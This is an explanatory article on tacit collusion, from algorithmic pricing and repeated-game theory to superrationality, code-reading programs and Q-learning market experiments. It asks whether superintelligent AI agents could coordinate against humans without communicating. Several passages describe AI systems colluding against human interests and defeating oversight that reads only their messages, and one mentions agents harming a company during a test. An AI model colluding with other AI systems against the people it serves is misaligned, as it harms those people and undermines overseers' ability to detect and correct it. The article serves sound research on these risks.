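# Tacit collusion among superintelligent agents: could AI systems learn to coordinate against humans without communicating?

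## What is tacit collusion, and what is feared of superintelligent agents?

Tacit collusion is coordination that benefits the participants at the expense of outsiders, without any agreement or communication between them. Each participant only watches what the others do and responds. In the standard example from economics, two sellers both keep their prices high without ever speaking to each other.

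*Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) describes a hypothetical case of two online booksellers that stock the same titles. The manager of one shop, unhappy with thin margins, hands pricing over to a program that tries different pricing rules to find the most profitable one, with little idea of how the program works. The manager of the other shop, unaware of this, does the same. Profits dip slightly for a while. Then prices and profits rise at both shops, and both managers keep their programs running. Customers now pay more for books, though neither shop has proposed anything to the other.

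Suppose that each shop has a few loyal customers, so competition does not drive profits to zero. Suppose also that when both charge $12, each earns $100 a day and neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Then $12 is the competitive price, which economists also call the Nash price. If both charged $18, each would earn $160 a day, the most they could earn by charging the same price. That is the monopoly price, the one a single owner of both shops would choose. Any price above $12 is supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

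Researchers place what happens between these two points on a collusion index, where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, compute it from profits:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^{N}$ the profit at competitive prices and $\pi^{M}$ the profit at monopoly prices. If the two shops both charge $15 and earn $145 each, the index is 45/60, or 0.75. Computed from prices instead, it is 3/6, or 0.5. The two differ because profit changes little near its peak, so sellers can earn most of the monopoly profit at a price well below the monopoly price. A reported index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed from profits or prices.

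The $18 price is hard to hold because either shop could earn more today by slightly undercutting the other and taking its customers, which economists call a deviation. The prospect that the other shop will respond with cuts of its own keeps the price up. Harrington defines collusion by this link between a firm's price now and its rivals' prices later. Under that definition, high prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers might have lobbied the government for a price floor, or a badly trained program might overcharge by mistake.

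If the two managers had agreed on $18 by telephone, their customers would have paid the same price, but the collusion would have been explicit, meaning that the members reached it through messages or an agreement. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) describes tacit collusion as the ability of a small group of sellers to coordinate, even without explicit agreement, to the detriment of consumers. Agents that collude through code words in innocent-looking text are colluding explicitly, because they are still exchanging messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, nevertheless puts hidden signalling in a separate category because it calls for different controls.

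### How a program learns a strategy that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Actions that earned more reward become more likely the next time the situation comes up. A pricing agent might observe the latest prices at both shops, choose its own next price, and receive the day's profit as its reward. It also has to try prices that look bad to find out whether they are. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much the next round's reward counts compared with this round's. At 0, only today's profit counts, so the threat of a price war tomorrow has no effect. The programmer chooses the reward and the discount factor, but the strategy comes out of the training, and the programmer may not anticipate it.

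In self-play, an agent's partners or rivals are copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also includes past versions of the agent. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains, an agent normally learns from an environment. In a two-player game, the opponent is the environment, so a designer can use the same algorithm to play the opponent. The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way.

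Two Go players can't both gain by colluding, because one player's win is the other's loss, but two sellers can both gain at the buyers' expense. The sellers also learn at the same time, so each faces a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues point out that no general theorem guarantees that such learners will settle on anything stable, so researchers have to run them to find out what they do.

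### The concern about superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make an argument about such systems that resembles the booksellers' story. If two AIs can reach their goals more easily by working together at the expense of humans, then it is rational for them to do so. Nobody has to program the collusion, which "may be a game-theoretic consequence of capably pursuing one's objectives." Some companies envision billions of AI agents working across the world, for instance as personal assistants, and Bengio and colleagues want developers to rule out collusion among them.

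Stated this briefly, the argument does not explain why either AI system would do its part in working against humans, even if both would gain by it. Both bookshops are better off at $18 than at $12, yet each has a reason to undercut the other. Bengio and colleagues suggest that superintelligences may find cooperation easier than humans do because they communicate quickly, because interpretability techniques (methods for reading the inner workings of a neural network) could show one system what another is doing, or because they follow a better theory of how to decide. They single out the case of several copies of one system, or a system and its improved successors. If these share the same goals, they have no reason to undercut each other.

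Collusion through fast communication would be explicit, however, so the danger that Bengio and colleagues describe is broader than tacit collusion. Tacit collusion is the part of that danger that would remain even if humans could read every message the machines sent each other.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), classifies the failures of groups of AI agents in more detail, by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

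Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to coordinate. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when language models that share a fishing lake catch so many fish that the stock collapses.

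Agents collude when they cooperate even though people wanted them to compete or to keep a check on one another. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites their work when it names undesirable collusion among the risks that designers of AI agents need to avoid.

This definition covers more than the booksellers' case. Hammond and colleagues doubt that a simple trading program can be said to intend to collude, and they expect the line between explicit and tacit collusion to blur among agents that communicate in ways very unlike human speech. They also count cases in which the agents were never rivals, because their interests were compatible from the start and only the humans lose. The booksellers' programs had to look at each other's prices, but Hammond and colleagues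 note that two agents' decisions can also match because of a common cause, with no exchange between the agents. Shared training might be such a cause.

### Five claims

The concern, as applied to tacit collusion, contains five claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Learning agents come to coordinate without anyone telling them to.
2. They need no communication to do it.
3. The people harmed can be humans at large, and not only the customers in some market.
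4. Greater capability makes such coordination more likely.
5. Laws and oversight built around agreements and messages fail to catch it.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, and the choice affects who they think is at risk and which defences they expect to work. If agents coordinate unprompted and without communicating, but only ever at the expense of customers, competition authorities have a new problem but humanity at large does not. If capable agents would work against humans but would need to exchange messages to do so, reading those messages is a good defence.

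Experiments with pricing algorithms bear directly on the first two claims. Calvano and colleagues put simple learning programs in a simulated market with no instruction to collude and no means of communication, and the programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. This shows that algorithms can learn to collude without communicating, but not how often they would do so elsewhere. Hammond and colleagues judged in 2025 that the vast majority of work on AI collusion was either speculative or limited to simple settings. Even *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper in favour of regulatory action, lists as a prominent objection that the results may be artefacts of stylised experiments and may not hold in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions.

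The remaining claims need further argument, and the third needs the most. The buyers in a simulated market are a demand curve, so they can only respond to higher prices by buying less, whereas humans who noticed that AI systems were working against them could retrain the systems or switch them off. Sellers also profit at the buyers' expense, so their interests conflict from the start. For AI agents in general, someone has to show that their goals conflict with human interests.

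The victim of collusion need not be a customer. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) defines collusion by the harm done and requires neither secrecy nor intention. Its example is an incident in which AI agents in a test set up by OpenAI harmed Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example is of limited use for understanding tacit collusion, because the same paper holds that agents must communicate, explicitly or implicitly, to collude. Harm to one company is also far smaller in scale than harm to humanity.

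Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Collusion, however, may get worse, because the colluding agents' objectives conflict with what people want, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that AI agents have two advantages over groups of humans in coordinating. They can exchange information at very high bandwidth, and they may all be copies of one underlying model, which reduces differences in their aims. The first advantage applies to explicit collusion rather than tacit.

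The pricing experiments do not show whether greater capability would help or hinder collusion. The programs that Calvano and colleagues used were far simpler than current AI systems, so collusion evidently does not require great capability. The number and type of sellers clearly matter. In the simulated markets of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model sellers raised prices by 22 percent and five by only 3 percent, and pairing a language model with a simpler kind of learner prevented lasting coordination. Greater capability may also hinder collusion, because an agent that is better at planning is presumably better at finding a deviation that its partners will not notice.

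The main US provision against cartels is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which judges have come to read as a ban on agreements to limit competition. As the judge Richard Posner put it, the law "just forbids" firms from "agreeing or conspiring not to compete." Harrington observes that successful plaintiffs almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication. The two managers in Harrington's story have neither communicated nor agreed on anything, and Harrington concludes that collusion by their programs is currently lawful.

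Some see no gap in the law, since it already tolerates tacit collusion among humans and, in their view, should not hold machines to a stricter standard. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* responds that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it assumes such collusion is difficult and unstable when firms act independently, and that this assumption fails for AI agents.

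Overseers face a similar difficulty when they rely on reading what agents write to each other. Reid and colleagues add that the organisation running a colluding agent usually profits from the collusion, so it has little reason to look for it. Overseers can also use evidence other than messages, and Reid and colleagues recommend that the marketplace itself watch for prices that move together across nominally independent sellers.

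## How can agents cooperate without communicating?

Two booksellers who never speak can both keep charging $18 if each expects that undercutting the other would lose more money later than it gains now. This works only if they keep competing in the same market. Game theorists have also asked whether agents who meet just once could cooperate by reasoning about each other. Neither kind of cooperation needs messages, but they rest on very different assumptions.

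### How repetition holds a price up

Suppose each seller charges the high price as long as the other always has, and after any deviation charges the competitive price forever. This permanent switch is the enforcement, a response that makes deviation unprofitable.

Let $\pi^C$ be a seller's profit per round while both keep to the high price, $\pi^D$ its profit in the round when it undercuts, and $\pi^N$ its profit at competitive prices. With a discount factor of $\delta$, profit $t$ rounds away counts $\delta^t$ times as much as profit now. Keeping to the high price is therefore worth

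$$\pi^C(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}.$$

A seller that deviates earns $\pi^D$ once and $\pi^N$ in every round after that. Staying is at least as good as deviating if

$$\frac{\pi^C}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;\pi^D+\frac{\delta\,\pi^N}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives the condition on the discount factor:

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{\pi^D-\pi^N}.$$

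The numerator is the one-off gain from undercutting, and the denominator is that gain plus the profit the seller then loses in each later round. If the gain is small compared with the loss, even fairly impatient sellers will keep the price up.

To put numbers on this, take the simulated market in which Calvano and colleagues ran their learning programs. Each customer buys from seller 1, buys from seller 2 or buys nothing. Under logit demand, a standard model of such choices, seller 1's share of the customers is

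$$q_1=\frac{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}.$$

Here $a$ is the quality of both products, set at 2, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices. The outside option of buying nothing has a value $a_0$ of 0. The differentiation parameter $\mu$, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to customers; the lower it is, the more readily they switch to the cheaper one. Each unit costs the seller 1, so seller 1's profit is $(p_1-1)\,q_1$. Solving for the best prices gives these figures:

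| Situation | Price | Share of customers | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 47% each | 0.2229 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 36% each | 0.3375 |
| One undercuts the monopoly price as profitably as it can | 1.662 | 62% | 0.4117 |
| The seller that it undercuts | 1.925 | 22% | 0.2008 |

The threshold discount factor is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, staying at the monopoly price is worth 0.3375 / 0.05, or 6.75. Deviating is worth 0.4117 now plus 0.95 × 0.2229 / 0.05 later, a total of about 4.65. Undercutting therefore raises a seller's immediate profit by about 0.07 but reduces its total discounted profit by almost a third.

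Ivaldi and colleagues translate discount factors into interest rates. A firm that can borrow and lend at a rate $R$ per round has a discount factor of $1/(1+R)$, so a threshold of 0.39 corresponds to an interest rate of about 154 percent per round. If a round is a day or a week, practically any firm is patient enough.

A threat deters only if the other side would carry it out. Sellers would carry out the threat of a price war, because a seller that expects its rivals to charge the competitive price can do no better than charge it too. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit the economist James Friedman with showing that the threat of a permanent return to competition can support cooperation.

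Harsher punishments can support higher prices or deter less patient sellers, but they may also cost the punisher money. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one targeted rival. Punishers need a reason to pay for such a campaign, and in the strategies Fudenberg and Maskin describe, the reason is that anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target.

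All of this depends on there always being a chance of another round. If both sellers know which round is the last, neither can be punished afterward for competing in it, so both compete. Cooperating in the second-to-last round then can't earn them cooperation in the last, so they compete there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin point out that people nevertheless tend to cooperate in long games with a fixed end. One explanation is that if there is even a small chance that a rival would retaliate against its own interest, it can be worth cooperating with that rival for most of the game.

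### What makes a high price harder to hold

More sellers make undercutting more tempting. Suppose $n$ sellers offer identical goods, so that competition drives profit to zero and whoever charges slightly less takes the whole market. If the market yields a total profit of $\pi$ at the high price, each seller earns $\pi/n$ by staying and $\pi$ by deviating once. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{\pi-\pi/n}{\pi-0}=1-\frac{1}{n},$$

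which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.9 for ten. Unequal sellers have more trouble than equal ones, because the smallest has the most to gain from taking the whole market. In a two-seller market, Ivaldi and colleagues show, a seller with a quarter of the customers needs a discount factor of 0.75.

By this formula, up to twenty equal sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could hold the monopoly price. But *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007), a study of mergers reviewed by the European Commission, found that the Commission saw tacit collusion as rare and largely confined to markets with two similar firms. This evidence concerns what a regulator believed, and a regulator can miss collusion. Still, the gap between two firms and twenty suggests that impatience is seldom what stops sellers from colluding. Ivaldi and colleagues suspect that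 large groups also have trouble settling on a common price, though they found little economic research on the question.

Slow detection gives a deviating seller more rounds of extra profit. If the others take $T$ rounds to respond, $\delta^T$ replaces $\delta$ in the condition. For two sellers of identical goods, the threshold for $\delta$ rises from 1/2 to $(1/2)^{1/T}$, which is 0.87 when $T$ is 5. In the logit market above, with a discount factor of 0.95, sellers can sustain the monopoly price if the response comes within 18 rounds, but not if it takes longer.

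Buyers can make tacit collusion harder by holding fewer, larger auctions. A supplier then gains more by underbidding its rivals in any one auction, and the rivals must wait longer to retaliate. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk as an example.

Anything else that reduces future profits relative to present ones also makes collusion harder. If an outsider might enter the market and sell at cost, the sellers have less to lose from a price war. Undercutting is more tempting during a boom, because sales are unusually high and the price war will come after they return to normal. Steady market growth makes collusion easier, as long as it doesn't attract new competitors.

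Noise causes a different problem because it can hide whether anyone cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models an industry in which each firm chooses how much to produce and then sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a rival overproduced or that demand was weak. If the firms ignored every low price, each could overproduce without being punished. So they use a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of rounds, then restrict output again.

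In this model, price wars break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though no firm ever cheats. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, because they can work out that no rival had a reason to overproduce. They fight the price war anyway, because cheating would otherwise become profitable.

Ivaldi and colleagues work through a simpler version with two sellers of identical goods. Each sees only its own sales, and in some rounds demand vanishes, so a seller with no customers can't tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it. If demand vanishes in at least half of the rounds, no price war is long enough to deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.95 and demand vanishing in one round out of ten, their equations imply price wars of two rounds, which cost the sellers about 16 percent of what they would earn if they could see each other's prices. If demand vanishes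 in four rounds out of ten, the price wars must last six rounds and cost about two thirds of those earnings.

The sellers also need to know the trigger price and how long a price war should last. Green and Porter concede in a footnote that such an arrangement could arise tacitly, but they find it more natural to assume an explicit agreement, because the arrangement is complicated and requires close coordination.

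### Why theory does not pick the outcome

We can use the condition on the discount factor to check whether a given price would hold once both sellers expect it, but not to predict which price they will come to expect. In the logit market, the threshold discount factor for a common price of 1.70 is only about 0.17, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could hold 1.70, 1.925, or any common price in between. They could also alternate between two prices. Or they could compete in every round forever, because a seller that expects competition has no reason to do anything else.

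The folk theorem generalises this. Every player has a reservation value, the payoff it can secure even if all the others try to minimise it. The theorem covers every combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than its reservation value. For each one, if the players are patient enough, some set of strategies yields those payoffs and no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

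Fudenberg and Maskin proved a stricter version, in which punishing deviations must also be in the players' interest. In their proof for two players, both respond to a deviation by holding each other's payoffs down for a set number of rounds, then resume cooperating. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition on the payoffs so that the players can reward those who punished.

The theorem leaves so much open because the equilibrium condition only tests whether strategies already fit together, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. It doesn't explain how players who have never communicated arrive at such strategies. Suppose two sellers are both willing to collude, but one expects a shared price of 1.925 and the other expects 1.70. The first will see the second's price as a deviation and start a price war.

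Ivaldi and colleagues write that theory identifies an industry's possible equilibria but does not predict which one will emerge. They add that even sellers who can see everything may disagree about what counts as cheating. One firm might see a Christmas promotion as a deviation, while another sees it as ordinary business.

The folk theorem is therefore weaker evidence that AI agents would collude than it may seem. It shows that patient agents *could* sustain either collusion or competition in many of the same situations.

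### Focal points

Players who can't talk need some other way to make their expectations match. One way is to use a focal point, an option that people pick independently because each expects the others to find it the obvious choice. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, made focal points famous.

Econlib's *Thomas Schelling* describes two classic examples. In one, two people win a reward if they name the same positive integer, and typically both name 1. In the other, people are asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no place or time arranged, and many choose noon at the clock in Grand Central Terminal. Grand Central works if it comes to both minds first, even if it is no better a meeting place than any other.

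A focal point can also help people who disagree about the best outcome. Schelling asked pairs of players to call heads or tails without consulting each other. They won money only if they matched, but one player would get more if both called heads and the other if both called tails. Of the 22 players who stood to gain more from heads, 16 chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who stood to gain more from tails. A pair made up of one random player from each group would match about 58 percent of the time, which is not much better than the 50 percent expected from tossing coins. But if everyone had chosen the side that paid them more, no pair would have won anything.

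Agents can coordinate on a focal point only if the same option stands out to all of them. Two sellers might both choose a round number, or the price they charged last month. Ivaldi and colleagues expect the choice of price to become less obvious as the number of sellers grows, particularly if the sellers differ. Copies of a single AI model would presumably find the same options obvious.

In a single meeting, however, a focal point can only settle which of several stable outcomes people choose. It can't give them a reason to pass up a gain. Suppose our two sellers meet once and must each charge either 1.925 or 1.473. If both charge 1.925, each earns 0.34. If only one charges 1.473, it earns 0.37 and its rival earns 0.12. A seller earns more at the lower price whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to charge 1.925 even if it is sure its rival will charge that "obvious" price.

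### Superrationality

This pricing problem is an example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who reason this way get $1 each instead of $3.

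Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, thought that sufficiently rational players would cooperate. If the problem has a rational answer, everyone who reasons correctly will reach it, just as two schoolchildren in different states will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. The players can therefore rule out the two outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves $3 each if they cooperate or $1 each if they defect, so both cooperate. Hofstadter called players superrational if they reason this way and rely on one another to do the same.

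The argument is easiest to accept for copies, because two runs of the same program that receive the same description of the game make the same choice. Near-copies sometimes differ, so the case for cooperating depends on how strongly their choices are correlated. Let $p$ be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever you choose. Cooperating then brings $3p$ on average, and defecting brings $p+5(1-p)$. Cooperating is better if $p$ is greater than 5/7, or about 71 percent.

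In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and asked each to make a single choice, to cooperate or defect, that would count in this game against all nineteen others. Each would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Several of the cooperators hadn't followed Hofstadter's reasoning either. One had tossed a coin, and another didn't want to go on record as a defector in an international journal.

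The defectors argued along the lines of causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge its options only by what they cause. One of them, Sidney Nagel, said that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." On this argument, the others' choices are already fixed, or at least beyond a player's influence, and defecting pays more whatever they are. Hofstadter's letter had even invited the players to imagine that everybody else had answered a week earlier.

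Hofstadter replied that this treats your reasoning as if it were unconnected to the reasoning that produced the other answers. If you divide 507 by 13 and get 49, then check your work and correct it to 39, the answers other people have already sealed in envelopes don't change, but you now expect them to be 39. In the same way, a player who concludes that defection is correct should expect the other players to have defected too.

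Oesterheld strengthens the argument in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* by considering exact copies. Defecting is still better for you if the others' choices are held fixed, whatever they are, but that reasoning is much less persuasive once you know that nineteen copies of you are following it too.

A causal decision theorist can accept every fact in this reply, including that copies who cooperate end up with more money than copies who defect, and still reject cooperation. On the causal view, your choice is only a sign of what the copy does, and you should not pay $1 or $2 to produce a favourable sign. The dispute, which remains open, is about whether a rational agent may count what its choice reveals about others or only what its choice causes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call Hofstadter's claim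 controversial "to say the least."

Oesterheld accepts Hofstadter's argument for superrationality but thinks it matters little between agents on Earth. We usually have other evidence about how people will behave, such as their past conduct, and our own decision adds little to that evidence. But arguments about superintelligence often involve copies of one system, whose decisions could be far more strongly correlated.

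Greater intelligence would not necessarily help, though. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Everyone does best if nobody pushes, but each player may worry that one of the others might waver, and that they may all have the same worry. Refraining is the better bet only if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10 percent, and it falls below that if each of them has a 12 percent chance of pushing. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and suspected that a group of sharp logicians would fall into it more easily than a group of "amiable slowpokes."

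### Programs that read each other's code

The causal objection no longer applies if the other player can see how you will decide. Suppose two people each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program receives the other's source code before it moves. Each person's code then affects what the other program does. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could do better by submitting a different one.

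The simplest cooperative program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If your opponent submits CliqueBot, you get $3 by submitting it too and at most $1 with anything else. Two CliqueBots therefore cooperate even though they play only once. But their code must match character by character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs.

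A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulation contains a simulation of the first program, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this problem with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

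It isn't obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it would seem just as consistent for both to find nothing and defect. In fact they always cooperate, if they can search long enough. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Write $\Box S$ for "there is a proof of $S$". According to the theorem, if a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove $\Box S \rightarrow S$, then it can prove $S$ itself. Let $A$ stand for "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ for "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then runs as follows:

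1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so $\Box A \rightarrow B$ and $\Box B \rightarrow A$.
2. Together these give $(\Box A \wedge \Box B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
3. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" contains a proof of each, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (\Box A \wedge \Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box(A \wedge B) \rightarrow (A \wedge B)$.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $A \wedge B$. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

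*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to show that a pair of FairBots is a program equilibrium. A player who replaces their FairBot with a program that defects gains nothing, because the other FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and also defects.

Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot can cooperate with programs that aren't copies of it, such as versions written in other programming languages and even versions that use somewhat different axioms. A practical version can't search for proofs forever, but Barasz and colleagues note that checking all proofs up to a large enough length is sufficient.

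From a selfish point of view, FairBot's one weakness is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could safely take the $5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

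All these programs must be able to read each other's source code, and the code they read must be the code that actually makes the move. The resulting cooperation counts as tacit if the code is already public, because each program is then only observing the other, much as a bookseller looks up a rival's price, but not if the programs send each other their code, which is an exchange of messages. Bengio and colleagues similarly suggested that superintelligent systems might use interpretability techniques to see what others are doing.

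## What did reinforcement learning agents do in simulated markets?

Theory leaves open whether sellers who start with no expectations about each other would ever settle on a high price. Calvano and colleagues tested this by having two simple learning programs compete on price for hundreds of thousands of rounds. Each program started with no information about customers, costs or the other program, and received only the two prices and its own profit.

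### How the programs learned

The simulation used the logit market from the previous section, with a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. In every round, each program picked one of 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). It stored only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations.

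The programs used Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, which here makes 3,375 cells. The cell $Q(s,a)$ holds its current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges price $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses well afterwards. After each round the program corrects a single cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

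$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The new estimate, in brackets, is the profit just earned, $\pi$, plus the value of the best price in the new situation $s'$, discounted by $\delta$, which was 0.95. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.15 and the cell for undercutting a high price is at 5.00. The program undercuts and earns 0.41, which is more than usual. But the best entry for the resulting situation is only 4.60, because low profits have tended to follow it. The new estimate is 0.41 + 0.95 × 4.60, or 4.78, so the cell falls to about 4.97 despite the high profit. If the rival keeps responding with low prices, many small corrections like this can teach a program not to undercut.

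To keep trying other prices, each program picked a price at random in round $t$ with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ instead of using its table. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, $\beta$ was 0.000004, so the probability of a random price fell from 100 percent at the start to 67 percent after 100,000 rounds, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million.

### What they charged

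Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with 1,000 sessions for each. They ended a session once neither program's preferred price in any of the 225 situations had changed for 100,000 rounds in a row. Nearly all sessions reached that point, typically after 400,000 to several million rounds. The collusion index, computed from profits at that point, averaged between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on the combination, and 0.85 in the version they studied most closely. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price.

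The arrangements differed from session to session, as one might expect from the folk theorem. In 28 percent of sessions both programs charged the same constant price, and in 37 percent each charged a different constant price. In the rest, prices cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

Collusion mostly disappeared in settings where theory rules it out. With a discount factor of 0.35, a little too low to sustain the monopoly price, the profit index fell to 0.16. The price grid alone can produce an index of about 0.12, because the competitive price falls between two of the 15 available prices. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned only slightly more than the grid could explain.

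Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, had Q-learning programs choose how much to produce, with the market price falling as total output rose. Two sellers would jointly earn 288 by competing and 324 by acting as a monopoly. Pairs of programs that remembered the previous round and valued future profit earned 318 on average. Pairs with no memory earned 315, although they couldn't make their output depend on what their rival had just done. With three or more sellers, programs without memory earned more than those with it.

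Waltman's thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*, which includes this study, proves how this can happen when two sellers choose between a high and a low output. If both happen to try the low output in the same round, it pays well and both keep choosing it. If one later experiments with the high output, collusion can break down. But in this model a program experiments less often when one option looks much better than the other, and the low output's apparent advantage during collusion is far larger than the high output's during competition. The pair therefore leaves collusion less often than it returns to it.

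So programs can earn high profits just because of how they happen to learn, with nothing to stop a cleverer rival from undercutting them. To find out whether their programs were different, Calvano and colleagues had to look at how the programs responded to a price cut.

### A forced price cut

After the two programs had settled on their prices, the researchers took control of one for a single round and made it undercut the other. In some sessions, both programs had settled on 1.78, the most common shared price.

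- **Round 1.** The researchers make one program charge the price that maximises its profit in that round, about 1.6. The other still charges 1.78, because it hasn't yet seen the cut. In the logit market, the cheater earns about 10 percent more than before.
- **Round 2.** The cheater is back under its own control. The rival cuts its price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.55. The cheater charges about the same, and each of them earns about a fifth less than before the cut.
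- **Round 3 onward.** Both raise their prices gradually. In most sessions they are back where they started after five to seven rounds.

Across all starting prices, the agent that cut its price usually lost 3 to 4 percent of its total discounted profit. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

Calvano and colleagues read this as reward and punishment, partly because small cuts led to larger ones. When the researchers lowered one program's price only from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs still dropped to about 1.55 in the next round. A system that was just drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it. The program whose price had been cut also kept its price low in round 2, when its rival's last price was still high, which makes sense if its table already reflected the coming price war. Across the combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the settings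 with harsher price cuts also had higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

The programs never learned to punish a price cut forever. Each would eventually have undercut the other by chance while experimenting, and permanent punishment would then have kept both at competitive prices. Later researchers have disputed whether the rival's price drop is really a punishment, but forcing one program to cut its price is clearly a better test for collusion than looking at high profits alone.

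### More sellers, unequal costs and random demand

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in one respect at a time:

| Market | Collusion index (profits) |
|---|---|
| Two equal sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller has half the other's costs | 0.76 |
| One seller has a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
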